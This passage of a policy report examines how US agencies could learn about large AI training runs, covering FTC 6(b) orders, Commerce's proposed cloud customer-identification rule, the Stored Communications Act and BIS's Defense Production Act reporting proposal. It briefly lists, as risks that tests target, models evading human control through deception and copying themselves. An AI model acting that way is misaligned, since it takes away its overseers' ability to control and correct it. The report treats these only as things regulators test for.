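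Ferguson also co-chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which in October told the whole industry to report safety incidents immediately. The FTC Act does not require such reports. The force will struggle to punish a company that doesn't report unless it can cite another statute or the company has promised to comply.

### What a section 6(b) order could reveal about a training run

The FTC is better placed than the other agencies discussed so far to reconstruct the run of 10^26 operations split between two providers. It could order the developer to list every large run since a given date, with the number and type of chips, the hours used, the total operations and the companies that supplied the hardware. It could also send matching orders to both providers, define how to count an operation, and add up the reported totals. It could order Google to report on training in its own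 data centers. The FTC has already asked Microsoft similar questions about training costs and capacity.

The Stored Communications Act lets an agency get basic account and payment records from a provider with a subpoena, but it requires a court order or the customer's consent for most other customer records. A provider could object to some questions by arguing that detailed machine readings fall in the second group. The developer can't raise that objection about its own records, so the FTC would do best to start with the developer.

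A company could also argue that training runs are outside the FTC's authority. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for reports and said that even "official curiosity" could justify one, provided the subject is within the agency's authority and the questions are reasonably relevant. A study of who can get enough computing to compete would easily meet that standard, but an order whose only stated purpose was national security would be more vulnerable to challenge.

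Timing is a bigger problem. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* explains that they had 45 days to answer and could petition to narrow or cancel the orders. If the FTC sent such an order on the first day of the 96-day run, the answer would be due almost halfway through. But the FTC would have no reason to send it then, because nobody has to tell the agency that the run has begun. In the partnership study, companies were still supplying information eight months after the orders went out.

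A standing rule would apply to every company that crossed the threshold, including those the agency had never heard of, and any that failed to report would violate it. A section 6(b) order binds only the companies it names. The FTC often names nine or fewer, because an agency that asks ten or more companies the same questions needs approval from the White House budget office. A company that ignores an order risks a penalty of less than $1,000 a day, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. However, a court can order the company to answer and punish it for contempt if it refuses.

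Because section 6(b) covers "annual" reports, the FTC could use it to impose something closer to a rule. The agency's tobacco studies have run for decades. In the 1970s, it required several hundred large manufacturers to report every year on each of their lines of business. Many sued, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the program in 1978, but the FTC later dropped it. The agency could use the same authority to require an annual report on training runs. Officials would learn which developers had crossed the threshold in the past year, but usually after the run had ended and sometimes after the model had gone on sale.

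## The Commerce Department's unfinished rule on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule specifically for companies that rent out computing power. It would have required them to identify their foreign customers and report certain AI models those customers trained. Unlike an FTC order, the rule would have applied to every American seller of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The first report on a training run would have been due about two weeks after the deal. Commerce has apparently never finalized the rule.

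### From hackers to AI models

Foreign hackers often rent servers from American companies. By the time investigators obtain a subpoena, the hackers may have moved to another rented server and destroyed the evidence on the old one. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are.

On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which was meant to make this harder. It directs Commerce to write rules that make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and let the commerce secretary restrict dangerous ones. O'Brien (2021) said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*. The Biden administration kept the order with some adjustments, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters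 Work Underway, Faces Uncertain Future*.

Commerce was slow to act on the 2021 order. The department asked the public for ideas in September 2021 and sent a draft to the White House budget office in August 2023, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News. That draft dealt only with the 2021 order. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110, better known for its reporting duties on AI developers, told Commerce to make cloud providers report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers also had to make their foreign resellers check identities. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) tied this order to the same national emergency over cyberattacks as the 2021 order. Commerce combined both orders' instructions in the proposal of January 29, 2024.

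Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law best known as the basis for sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, he may block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He may also require people to keep records of those transactions and report on them. In 2015, President Obama declared the emergency that the cloud rule relies on, and it lapses unless the president renews it every year.

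IEEPA suits customer checks fairly well, because it expressly mentions records and reports. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the statute does not authorize tariffs, which it never mentions. But IEEPA gives Commerce no power over a deal without a foreign interest, so the rule could not cover an ordinary rental between an American developer and an American cloud company. The president also may not use IEEPA to regulate the exchange of informational materials with foreigners, even indirectly. Federal judges relied partly on that limit in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, and a foreign publisher that lost its American web host could raise the same objection.

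The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, issued the proposal. Its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which was new when Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* described the plan, would carry out the rule. This office mainly examines whether technology from countries that the government considers adversaries endangers American users. In 2024, for example, it banned sales of the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. Under the cloud rule, by contrast, the supplier would be American and the customer foreign.

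### Which companies and customers the rule would cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) defines a provider as any "United States person" that offers IaaS. That phrase covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anyone located in the United States. American resellers count as providers, so a small firm that rents servers from Amazon and resells access to them would need to check its customers' identities, although it could adopt Amazon's procedures for doing so.

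The proposed rule covers foreign branches of American companies but not their foreign subsidiaries. This could leave a wide gap, because large cloud companies often sell to Europeans through European subsidiaries. The text doesn't make clear whether a subsidiary that sells access to its parent's machines counts as a foreign reseller. If it does, the parent would have to make it run the same checks.

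The broad definition of IaaS includes storage, networks and processing on which customers can run software they choose, even in a free trial. Rented AI chips clearly qualify. Commerce also meant to include proxy services, which hide a user's internet address, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. A finished chatbot would not qualify, since the customer can't choose the software.

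Commerce estimated that this included between 25 and 1,837 companies. It reached the higher figure by counting every telecommunications reseller in the country, whether or not the firm sold cloud services. The estimated annual cost therefore ranged from about $271,000 to $171.7 million.

The rule would cover any customer that isn't a United States person. A foreign developer couldn't avoid the rule by setting up a company in Delaware, because the account would still be covered if any beneficial owner were foreign. A beneficial owner is an individual who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. Commerce didn't define "substantial control" and asked for comments on its meaning. The definition matters for a widely held foreign company, which may have no 25% shareholder. If Americans ran its Delaware subsidiary, the provider would have to decide whether an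 executive at the foreign parent had substantial control over the subsidiary.

### What a customer identification program would do

Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program, a term from banking, where the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 led to similar programs for new accounts. The provider would have to determine whether a prospective customer and its beneficial owners were American. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

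For a foreign customer, the provider would collect:

- the name and address, the places from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, its country of organization and beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each use.

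The provider would then have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It could examine documents, use other methods such as database checks, or combine them, as long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Its program would have to include rules for when to refuse an account, when to let a customer use one under restrictions while checks continued, and when to close one. The provider would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

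Much of this depends on the provider's own judgment of risk. That makes sense in an industry where one customer rents a $5 web server and another rents 30,000 chips. But two providers could treat the same customer quite differently, so a hacker turned away by one would look for another that is less careful.

Commerce would oversee the programs mostly through paperwork. Each provider would certify every year that its program met the rule and had kept up with new threats. The form would list the provider's foreign resellers, describe its tools for detecting cyberattacks and large training runs, and give details of foreign accounts whose owners it had failed to verify. Commerce could demand a copy of any program within ten days, assess a provider's compliance at its own discretion, and request an audit. The proposal doesn't mention entering data centers or reading their meters, which officials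 would need to do to check a provider's count of operations.

A provider could get an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved program to detect and stop abuse. Cooperation with law enforcement would count in its favor. An exempt provider would still have to report AI training.

### Cutting off customers and countries

The proposal would also let the commerce secretary impose two "special measures." One would bar American providers from opening or keeping accounts for a particular foreign person, or set conditions on those accounts. The other would do the same for people in a particular country. The secretary would need reasonable grounds to find that the person had shown a pattern of using or selling American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or that a significant number of people in the country were doing so. He would also consult the attorney general and the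 secretaries of state, defense, the treasury and homeland security, among others, and weigh the harm to American companies and their legitimate customers.

A measure would last up to a year unless the secretary extended it. The proposal contradicts itself on when a measure would take effect. The explanatory part sets the start at 30 days after publication, while the draft regulation would not require any provider to act for 180 days. With either delay, a measure would work much better against a foreign reseller with a known record of helping criminals than against hackers who change servers within days.

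IEEPA sets the penalties. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Willful violations can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Because the maximum civil penalty rises with the transaction's value, it is serious even for a frontier training run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 30,000 chips for 96 days costs about $138 million, so a provider that hid the deal could face a civil penalty of up to about $276 million.

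### The duty to report AI training

A provider would have to report any deal with a foreign person, or on a foreign person's behalf, that led or could lead to the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty would begin once the provider knew of the deal. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such a deal, which officials could infer from willful blindness. A provider therefore couldn't avoid the duty by not asking a customer with 30,000 chips what they were for.

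Commerce did not specify which models counted under its draft rule, and planned to set the technical conditions later in separate notices. The draft lists abilities that could help an attacker, including finding software vulnerabilities, writing deceptive messages and spreading disinformation. Almost any capable language model can write a deceptive message, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture all sufficiently large models.

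Executive Order 14110 set a temporary test for use until Commerce chose its own. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data center with a fast network and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s. In the number format used in this report's example, 30,000 H100 chips have a combined peak of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. They could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 96 days, but a cluster would need about 100,000 such chips to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. The order also didn't specify a number format, although chips are faster in less precise formats. Providers could not tell from the proposal whether Commerce would keep, tighten or replace this test.

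The report would identify the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations, name the type of chip and give the expected start and end dates. It would also describe how the trained model would be protected from theft and list security incidents from the past four years that exposed source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Commerce estimated that such a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic because the provider would have to get much of the information from its customer.

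### A foreign company contracts for a training run

In the simplest of the proposal's four examples, Corporation A, a foreign company, signs an agreement to train a model on the machines of Corporation B, an American provider. Corporation A's technical specifications show that the model meets Commerce's conditions, so the transaction is covered.

Suppose that Commerce had set the threshold at 10^26 operations and that A starts its 96-day run on the day it signs. B has already verified A's identity and must report by day 15, when the run is less than one-sixth complete. If Commerce sends questions that day, B has another 15 days to answer, so officials could have a fairly full account by day 30. That is much faster than the FTC could get one through an order, and the process doesn't depend on an official happening to ask.

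It is less clear what Commerce could do with the report. The proposal would not let it delay a run because the model is large or untested. Commerce would need evidence of malicious cyber activity to impose a special measure, and under the 180-day provision the measure would take effect long after A had finished. The report would therefore serve mainly as a warning, and the government would have to use some other law to act on it.

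In another of Commerce's examples, an American cloud company buys a stake in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. Such deals were common. A month after the proposal appeared, Microsoft announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral that included a €15 million investment and access to Azure's machines. A deal can also become reportable later, if changes during training give the provider reason to believe that a model will meet the conditions. In the remaining example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines it keeps in someone else's data center. The company training the model must report the transaction, but the data center's owner need not.

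If A splits its run equally between two American providers and gives each the specifications for the whole model, both would have to report, and Commerce could match the reports by the names of A's owners. But if A describes its contracts as two separate projects of 5 × 10^25 operations, each provider would see a run below the threshold and might have no reason to suspect there was another half. The proposal has no rule for adding rentals together. No one would have to report an American developer's run, whether it was split or done entirely at one provider.

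### Objections from industry

Commerce received 21 comments on its 2021 request and responded to them in the proposal. The strongest objection, which Commerce didn't answer directly, was that the checks wouldn't work because skilled hackers know how to get around identity verification. The proposal's beneficial-owner checks would make a shell company less useful, but they would do little against a hacker with a stolen identity and credit card. They would probably work better against a company that wants months on a large cluster, since it has to sign a contract and pay a very large bill.

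Companies also complained about cost and asked for flexible, risk-based checks, a request Commerce largely accepted. It left out national identification numbers because they would be too burdensome to verify. It also agreed with commenters who said that rules for foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order. Some warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud providers, so Commerce made competitive harm one of the factors the secretary must consider. Others worried about European and Californian privacy law, and Commerce replied that the information was either not protected by those laws or exempt.

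That reply is rather brief for a rule that would require a log of when and from where foreign customers used their accounts. The loss of privacy would most hurt people with good reason to hide, such as a dissident who rents a small server to get around censorship at home. The proposal would allow only employees who needed the records to access them, but the records could still be stolen or subpoenaed.

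The AI duty was new in the 2024 proposal, so earlier comments had not addressed it. The comment period closed on April 29, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The technology policy think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but found "multiple deficiencies" that would make the measures ineffective. Agencies normally answer such comments when they publish a final rule, which Commerce has not yet done.

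### The Stored Communications Act

The proposal does not discuss a privacy statute that may forbid part of what it would require providers to do. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, a description that fits cloud providers well. These companies may not knowingly give the government a customer's records unless an exception applies. The exceptions include subpoenas and court orders, the customer's consent, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but none covers a report that a regulation requires.

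The identity checks mostly avoid this problem. The provider would keep the records itself, and they closely resemble the basic subscriber records that the act already lets officials subpoena. The rule would ensure that the provider had them when a subpoena arrived. The AI report is different because the provider would have to send customer information to Commerce without a subpoena, and some of that information goes beyond basic subscriber records.

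| Information in the AI report | What the act normally requires |
|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number, payment details, internet addresses and times of access | A subpoena |
| Type of chip rented, length of the rental | Probably a subpoena, as records of the type and length of service |
| Estimated operations, expected end of the run | Probably a court order |
| The provider's own security practices | Nothing, unless they reveal a customer's records |

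To get the court order, officials must offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. They could seldom do this, because training a large model is not a crime. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the law also protects foreigners whose data an American company stores in the United States.

Commerce could argue that IEEPA gives the president his own power to demand reports on foreign transactions. But the privacy act came nine years later and deals specifically with what these companies may tell the government. Courts usually favor the later and more specific law, and they would decide the question without deferring to Commerce. A provider that guessed wrong about which law prevails could be penalized for not reporting or sued by its customer for reporting.

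Providers could partly solve the problem by renting large clusters only to foreign customers who agree in advance to the reports. The proposal would have providers notify customers about disclosures, but notice is not consent. Even a customer who consented might argue that the consent was not voluntary because a regulation demanded it. Commerce could instead question the developer, as the FTC could, but it would struggle to enforce a demand against a foreign company with no office or assets in the United States. The safest course would be for Congress to write an exception for reports on large training runs. A law on domestic customers would need the same exception.

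### Where the rule stands in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the 2021 order, which he signed himself, appears to remain in force. President Biden's message to Congress that month, published as *House Document 119-13*, still cited the 2021 order as part of the cyber emergency. MeriTalk reports that Trump amended Obama's emergency order in June 2025, which suggests that he meant to keep using it.

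There is no sign that Commerce has finished or withdrawn the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Reports in November 2026 that dated the proposal to that year were wrong, since it was almost three years old by then. The proposal is separate from the November 2026 export rule and from a draft rule on worldwide permits for AI chip exports, which Commerce withdrew in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

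Federal agencies publish their plans for new rules twice a year. Kreinik (2026), in *Commerce Department Publishes Rulemaking Docket*, discussed Commerce's latest list in July. A summary of that list, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not show the cloud proposal as planned, completed or withdrawn. The law firm covered only rules that affect international trade, so it may have left the proposal out. But its summary lists other projects of the office that would run the cloud rule, including one on the risks of certain data center transactions, which Commerce did not expect to act on within a year. The cloud proposal is probably dormant, and Commerce can leave it that way indefinitely.

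If Commerce revived the rule, the 2021 order would still support the identity checks and special measures. The AI report would have a weaker basis, because the order that called for it has been revoked and the 2021 order addresses the use of cloud services for cyberattacks, not model training. The last public comment period also ended in April 2024, and the draft under review didn't specify which models it covered. To require the AI reports now, Commerce would probably need a new instruction from the president and a new proposal that defines the models covered.

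## The attempt to make AI developers and owners of large clusters report to Commerce

The rule on foreign cloud customers would not have given Commerce any information about American developers training models in the United States. Executive Order 14110 covered those developers in a separate section. In September 2024, BIS, the department's export control bureau, proposed a rule to implement that section. It would have required American companies to report every quarter on their largest training runs and computing clusters, including those in their own data centers. This proposal is the closest the United States has come to a standing federal reporting rule for frontier AI.

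### What the executive order required

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as the Federal Register printed it, told Commerce to demand reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to do so. These companies had to report on:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept the weights safe;
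- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The section also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. Before training a model, a developer can't be sure what it will be able to do, so the order set numerical thresholds that applied until Commerce chose its own. The threshold for training runs was again 10^26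 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was again 10^20 FLOP/s in a single data center, with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Each threshold triggered reporting on its own, unlike those in the order's test for foreign customers' models. A company had to report a large enough training run on any cluster, and a large enough cluster even if nobody was training a model on it.

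### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, and took comments for a month. The rule would have covered the same American individuals and organizations as the cloud proposal, including universities. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take new respondents a combined total of about 5,000 hours a year.

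Each of these companies would have emailed BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 to report any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one, though it could have asked for more time to clarify. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

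A developer planning to start a 96-day run on May 1 would have had to notify BIS by April 15 at the latest. If BIS had sent its questions that day, the answers would have been due on May 15, about two weeks into the run. A developer that decided on April 16 to do the same run and started the next day would not have had to notify BIS until July 15, day 90 of the run, and its answers would have been due more than three weeks after training ended. But few companies could arrange a run of this size so quickly, so BIS would usually have had months of notice. It could have used that time only to ask questions, because the proposal gave it no power to delay a run or block a model's release.

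The questions had to cover the order's three topics, and BIS could add others about safety, reliability or national security. BIS mentioned tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or influence events, and whether it could copy itself. None of the listed topics covers a cluster's location or computing power, although the order required owners to report both, so BIS would have had to add questions about them.

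The draft also did not make clear what counts as one run. It defined training to include both initial training and later fine-tuning, but had no rule for adding the stages together. A developer could use 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The total is above the threshold, but the developer might count the stages as two runs, each below it. This would matter more today, since developers now use much more computing in the later stages.

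Companies would have had to hand over some of their most valuable secrets. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, bars officials from publishing confidential survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. An official who willfully broke this rule could face a fine or prison. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

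The draft set no penalties, so BIS would have relied on those in the act. The maximum fine for a company that doesn't comply is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is negligible compared with the cost of a frontier training run, or with the roughly $276 million a provider could owe for concealing a comparable rental to a foreigner. The act also allows up to a year in prison for willful violations, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. An executive would probably take those threats much more seriously than the fine.

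### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The earlier figure of about 100,000 H100s for a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s assumes 16-bit numbers, and it changes with the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. Nvidia publishes a peak speed for each format, and dividing 10^20 by that speed gives the size of the smallest reportable cluster. For 16-bit numbers on an H100, for example,

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips.

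| Number format | Peak speed of one H100 (FLOP/s) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit data (Nvidia's TF32 mode) | 4.95 × 10^14 | about 202,000 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | about 25,300 |

With sparsity, the chip skips some multiplications by zero, which doubles its advertised speed. The proposal excluded sparsity, which ruled out the last row, but BIS didn't choose among the other three. A company with 60,000 H100s would have been well under the threshold if measured in 16-bit numbers, at 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and over it in 8-bit numbers, at 1.2 × 10^20.

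The draft counted a cluster's "theoretical maximum" speed "for AI training", which suggests its speed in the fastest format that developers use to train models. In 2024 many developers still trained mainly in 16-bit formats, but that December the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a leading model trained largely in 8-bit numbers. The threshold is therefore probably best read as about 50,500 chips, counted at their 8-bit speed. Fewer of the newer chips would be needed, about 22,000 in the case of Nvidia's B200s.

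A cluster exactly at the threshold, operating at 40% of its peak, would complete 10^26 operations, enough to make a training run reportable, in 29 days. The 30,000 H100s in the running example fall below the cluster threshold at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, so nobody would have had to report the cluster, even though the developer would have had to report the run.

BIS also changed the order's network test in two ways. It raised the minimum speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which could have excluded many older clusters, because builders commonly gave each H100 a 400 Gbit/s connection but often gave its predecessor, the A100, only 200. The draft didn't specify whether the minimum applied to each connection or to a whole machine, which usually holds eight chips. BIS also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. Two neighboring buildings joined by a fast link might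 then have counted as a single cluster, although a company could have argued that the draft's phrase "data center networking" meant a network inside one site.

### Who would have reported a rented cluster

The duty to report a training run applied to whoever was "conducting" it. If a developer rented the machines, this most naturally meant the developer, because it chose the data, started the training and knew how long it would last. This would have solved much of the problem of split runs. A developer that split a run between two cloud companies, using 15,000 chips at each, would still have had to report the whole run, because it conducted all 10^26 operations. But neither provider would have had a reportable cluster, so BIS would have had no independent account to compare with the developer's.

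Responsibility for a rented cluster was less clear. The duty applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. A cloud company that bought 120,000 H100s and linked them together had plainly acquired one. But BIS didn't define possession, so a developer that rented the whole cluster for three years might or might not have had to report it too. The developer would decide what the machines computed, but the cloud company would still own the chips and control the building.

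The developer could reasonably assume that the provider would report the hardware it had bought. The provider might assume that its only customer now possessed the cluster, especially if the provider had built the site to the developer's design. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) describes the rule as covering both AI developers and computing providers, so it would have been safer for both to report. BIS could easily have removed a duplicate report but would have found it much harder to notice a missing one.

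The wording was also unclear about existing clusters. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* refers to companies "acquiring or possessing" clusters, as the executive order does, but the draft regulation refers to "coming into possession", which describes an event. A cloud company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect might have argued that it had nothing to report, although BIS's explanation suggests that the agency meant to cover such companies.

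A data center landlord that supplied only space and electricity did not possess the chips, so its tenant would have reported both the cluster and the training run. Google would also have reported both when it trained models in its own data centers. If a foreign developer rented a large cluster in the United States, the American provider would have had to report the cluster, but the developer generally would not have had to report its training run under this rule.

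### Whether the Defense Production Act covers AI oversight

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, during the Korean War. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and pay companies to expand production. To use those powers well, officials need to know what industry can make.

Supporters of the AI reports relied on section 705. It lets the president obtain information, require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". These powers cover nearly everything an AI regulator would want, including visits to data centers, but BIS proposed to use only written notices and answers. The section also expressly permits studies of the industrial base's capacity to support national defense.

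Critics could point to the end of the same sentence, which requires the information to be necessary or appropriate "to the enforcement or the administration of" the act. On this view, officials may ask what a factory can produce because they might place an order or offer a subsidy, but the act contains no program for making commercial AI safe. Its definition of national defense lists military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". A chatbot's tendency to give dangerous answers to the public is hard to fit into that list. At a House hearing in March 2024 called "White House Overreach on AI", Republicans and some witnesses objected to using a wartime production law to supervise a commercial technology.

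BIS tried to connect each question to defense supply. Manufacturers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could develop advanced models and whether to encourage more development. It needed test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, and it needed security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. BIS also argued that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used advanced models to make weapons.

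The argument is persuasive for models the military might buy. It is weaker for questions about what a criminal or terrorist could do with a commercial model, because the answers mainly help officials judge whether the model is safe for the public. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it described the reports as vital to ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", though it linked that aim to national defense.

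BIS could have made a better case by quoting the whole definition of national defense. Its proposal left out the sentence in which Congress added "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". A model that can break into power companies and hospitals clearly bears on protecting infrastructure. A court has to apply the definition as Congress widened it, although critics often complain about the act's breadth and Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects to subsidies "under an ever-expanding definition of national defense".

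*Loper Bright* is also less of a threat to this use of the DPA than to the FCC's theories. The Supreme Court recognized in that case that Congress can explicitly give an official discretion, and it mentioned "appropriate" as a word that does so. Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion". Critics would probably respond that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political importance. A reporting duty for at most 15 large companies hardly seems to raise such a question, though a power to license or stop training runs might.

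The duty's permanence was another weak point. The DPA requires officials to define an inquiry's scope and purpose before they begin, and BIS normally uses section 705 to survey a particular industry at another agency's request. The AI rule would have continued indefinitely and let BIS ask about almost any safety risk, but BIS planned to use the paperwork clearance it already had for industrial surveys. A judge who accepted a single survey of AI developers could still have doubted that section 705 authorized quarterly reports with no end date.

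No court appears to have ruled on any of this. On balance, the text favors BIS's authority to ask about the existence and size of training runs and clusters, the security of model weights, and tests for cyberattack abilities. Safety questions unrelated to defense or infrastructure would have been much easier to challenge.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) also raised a practical objection, questioning the use of computing thresholds to decide which models to cover. DeepSeek's V3 soon lent that objection some support. It competed with leading American models, though by the usual method of estimation its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

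### What Commerce collected before the order's revocation

The executive order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports, which wasn't enough time to write a regulation. Instead, on January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. BIS later said it had received information covering the order's requirements. The 2024 proposal didn't name the companies or describe their answers, and the act's confidentiality rule limits officials' freedom to release them.

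The survey was probably better at collecting information about models than about clusters, because a specialist cloud company with a very large cluster but no model of its own might not have received it. The answers also covered only one point in time, so they would have become outdated as companies started new training runs. The quarterly reports were meant to fix both problems.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of promoting American AI leadership. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the rule as unfinished two months before the revocation. BIS appears never to have made it final, so no company had to file the quarterly reports.

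The administration has since preferred voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models" for early government oversight. The order does not require a license or approval before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Trump's revocation did not change the DPA. Commerce got its survey power from an order President Obama issued in 2012, which the Congressional Research Service still described as in effect in August 2026. BIS still runs industrial surveys. In November, Newsroom America reported that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defense. Commerce could probably send AI developers another survey without a new law, but quarterly reports would require a new rule.

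### An act that expires on December 11

Most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, lately for short periods. The act lapsed in October 2025 and came back in November with an expiry date of January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress moved that date to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

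The act was extended again in September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, would move its expiry to December 11, and Trump signed the resulting bill on September 2. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions extensions for a broad range of programs but doesn't list the DPA. However, Trump invoked the act on October 22 to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so he evidently considered it still in force. Section 705 was therefore almost certainly available to Commerce at the beginning of December 2026.

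A few sections of the act are permanent, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the survey power among them. If Congress misses the deadline, Commerce will lose its authority to demand new answers until Congress restores it. A quarterly AI report due on January 15 would have no legal basis during the gap.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the law to September 30, 2031. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000 and create a subcommittee of officials to study how technologies such as AI affect national defense. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill as of August. Congress may instead pass another short extension. According to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), one of the most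 likely outcomes is a temporary funding bill into January or March 2027, with narrow extensions of other expiring laws.

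## Export controls and remote access to AI chips

BIS has a firmer legal basis for controlling AI chips than it had for asking about training runs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which doesn't expire, lets BIS require a license before anyone sends a sensitive American product abroad, moves it from one foreign country to another, or passes it to a new user within a foreign country. The controls cover goods, software and technology, but for most of the history of cloud computing BIS did not think they covered renting a computer.

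In January 2009, BIS advised that a company selling computing power over a network was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The customer sent data and received results, while the machine stayed in place. BIS reaffirmed this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server, provided they couldn't download it or receive its code.

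### How a Chinese company could rent chips it could not buy

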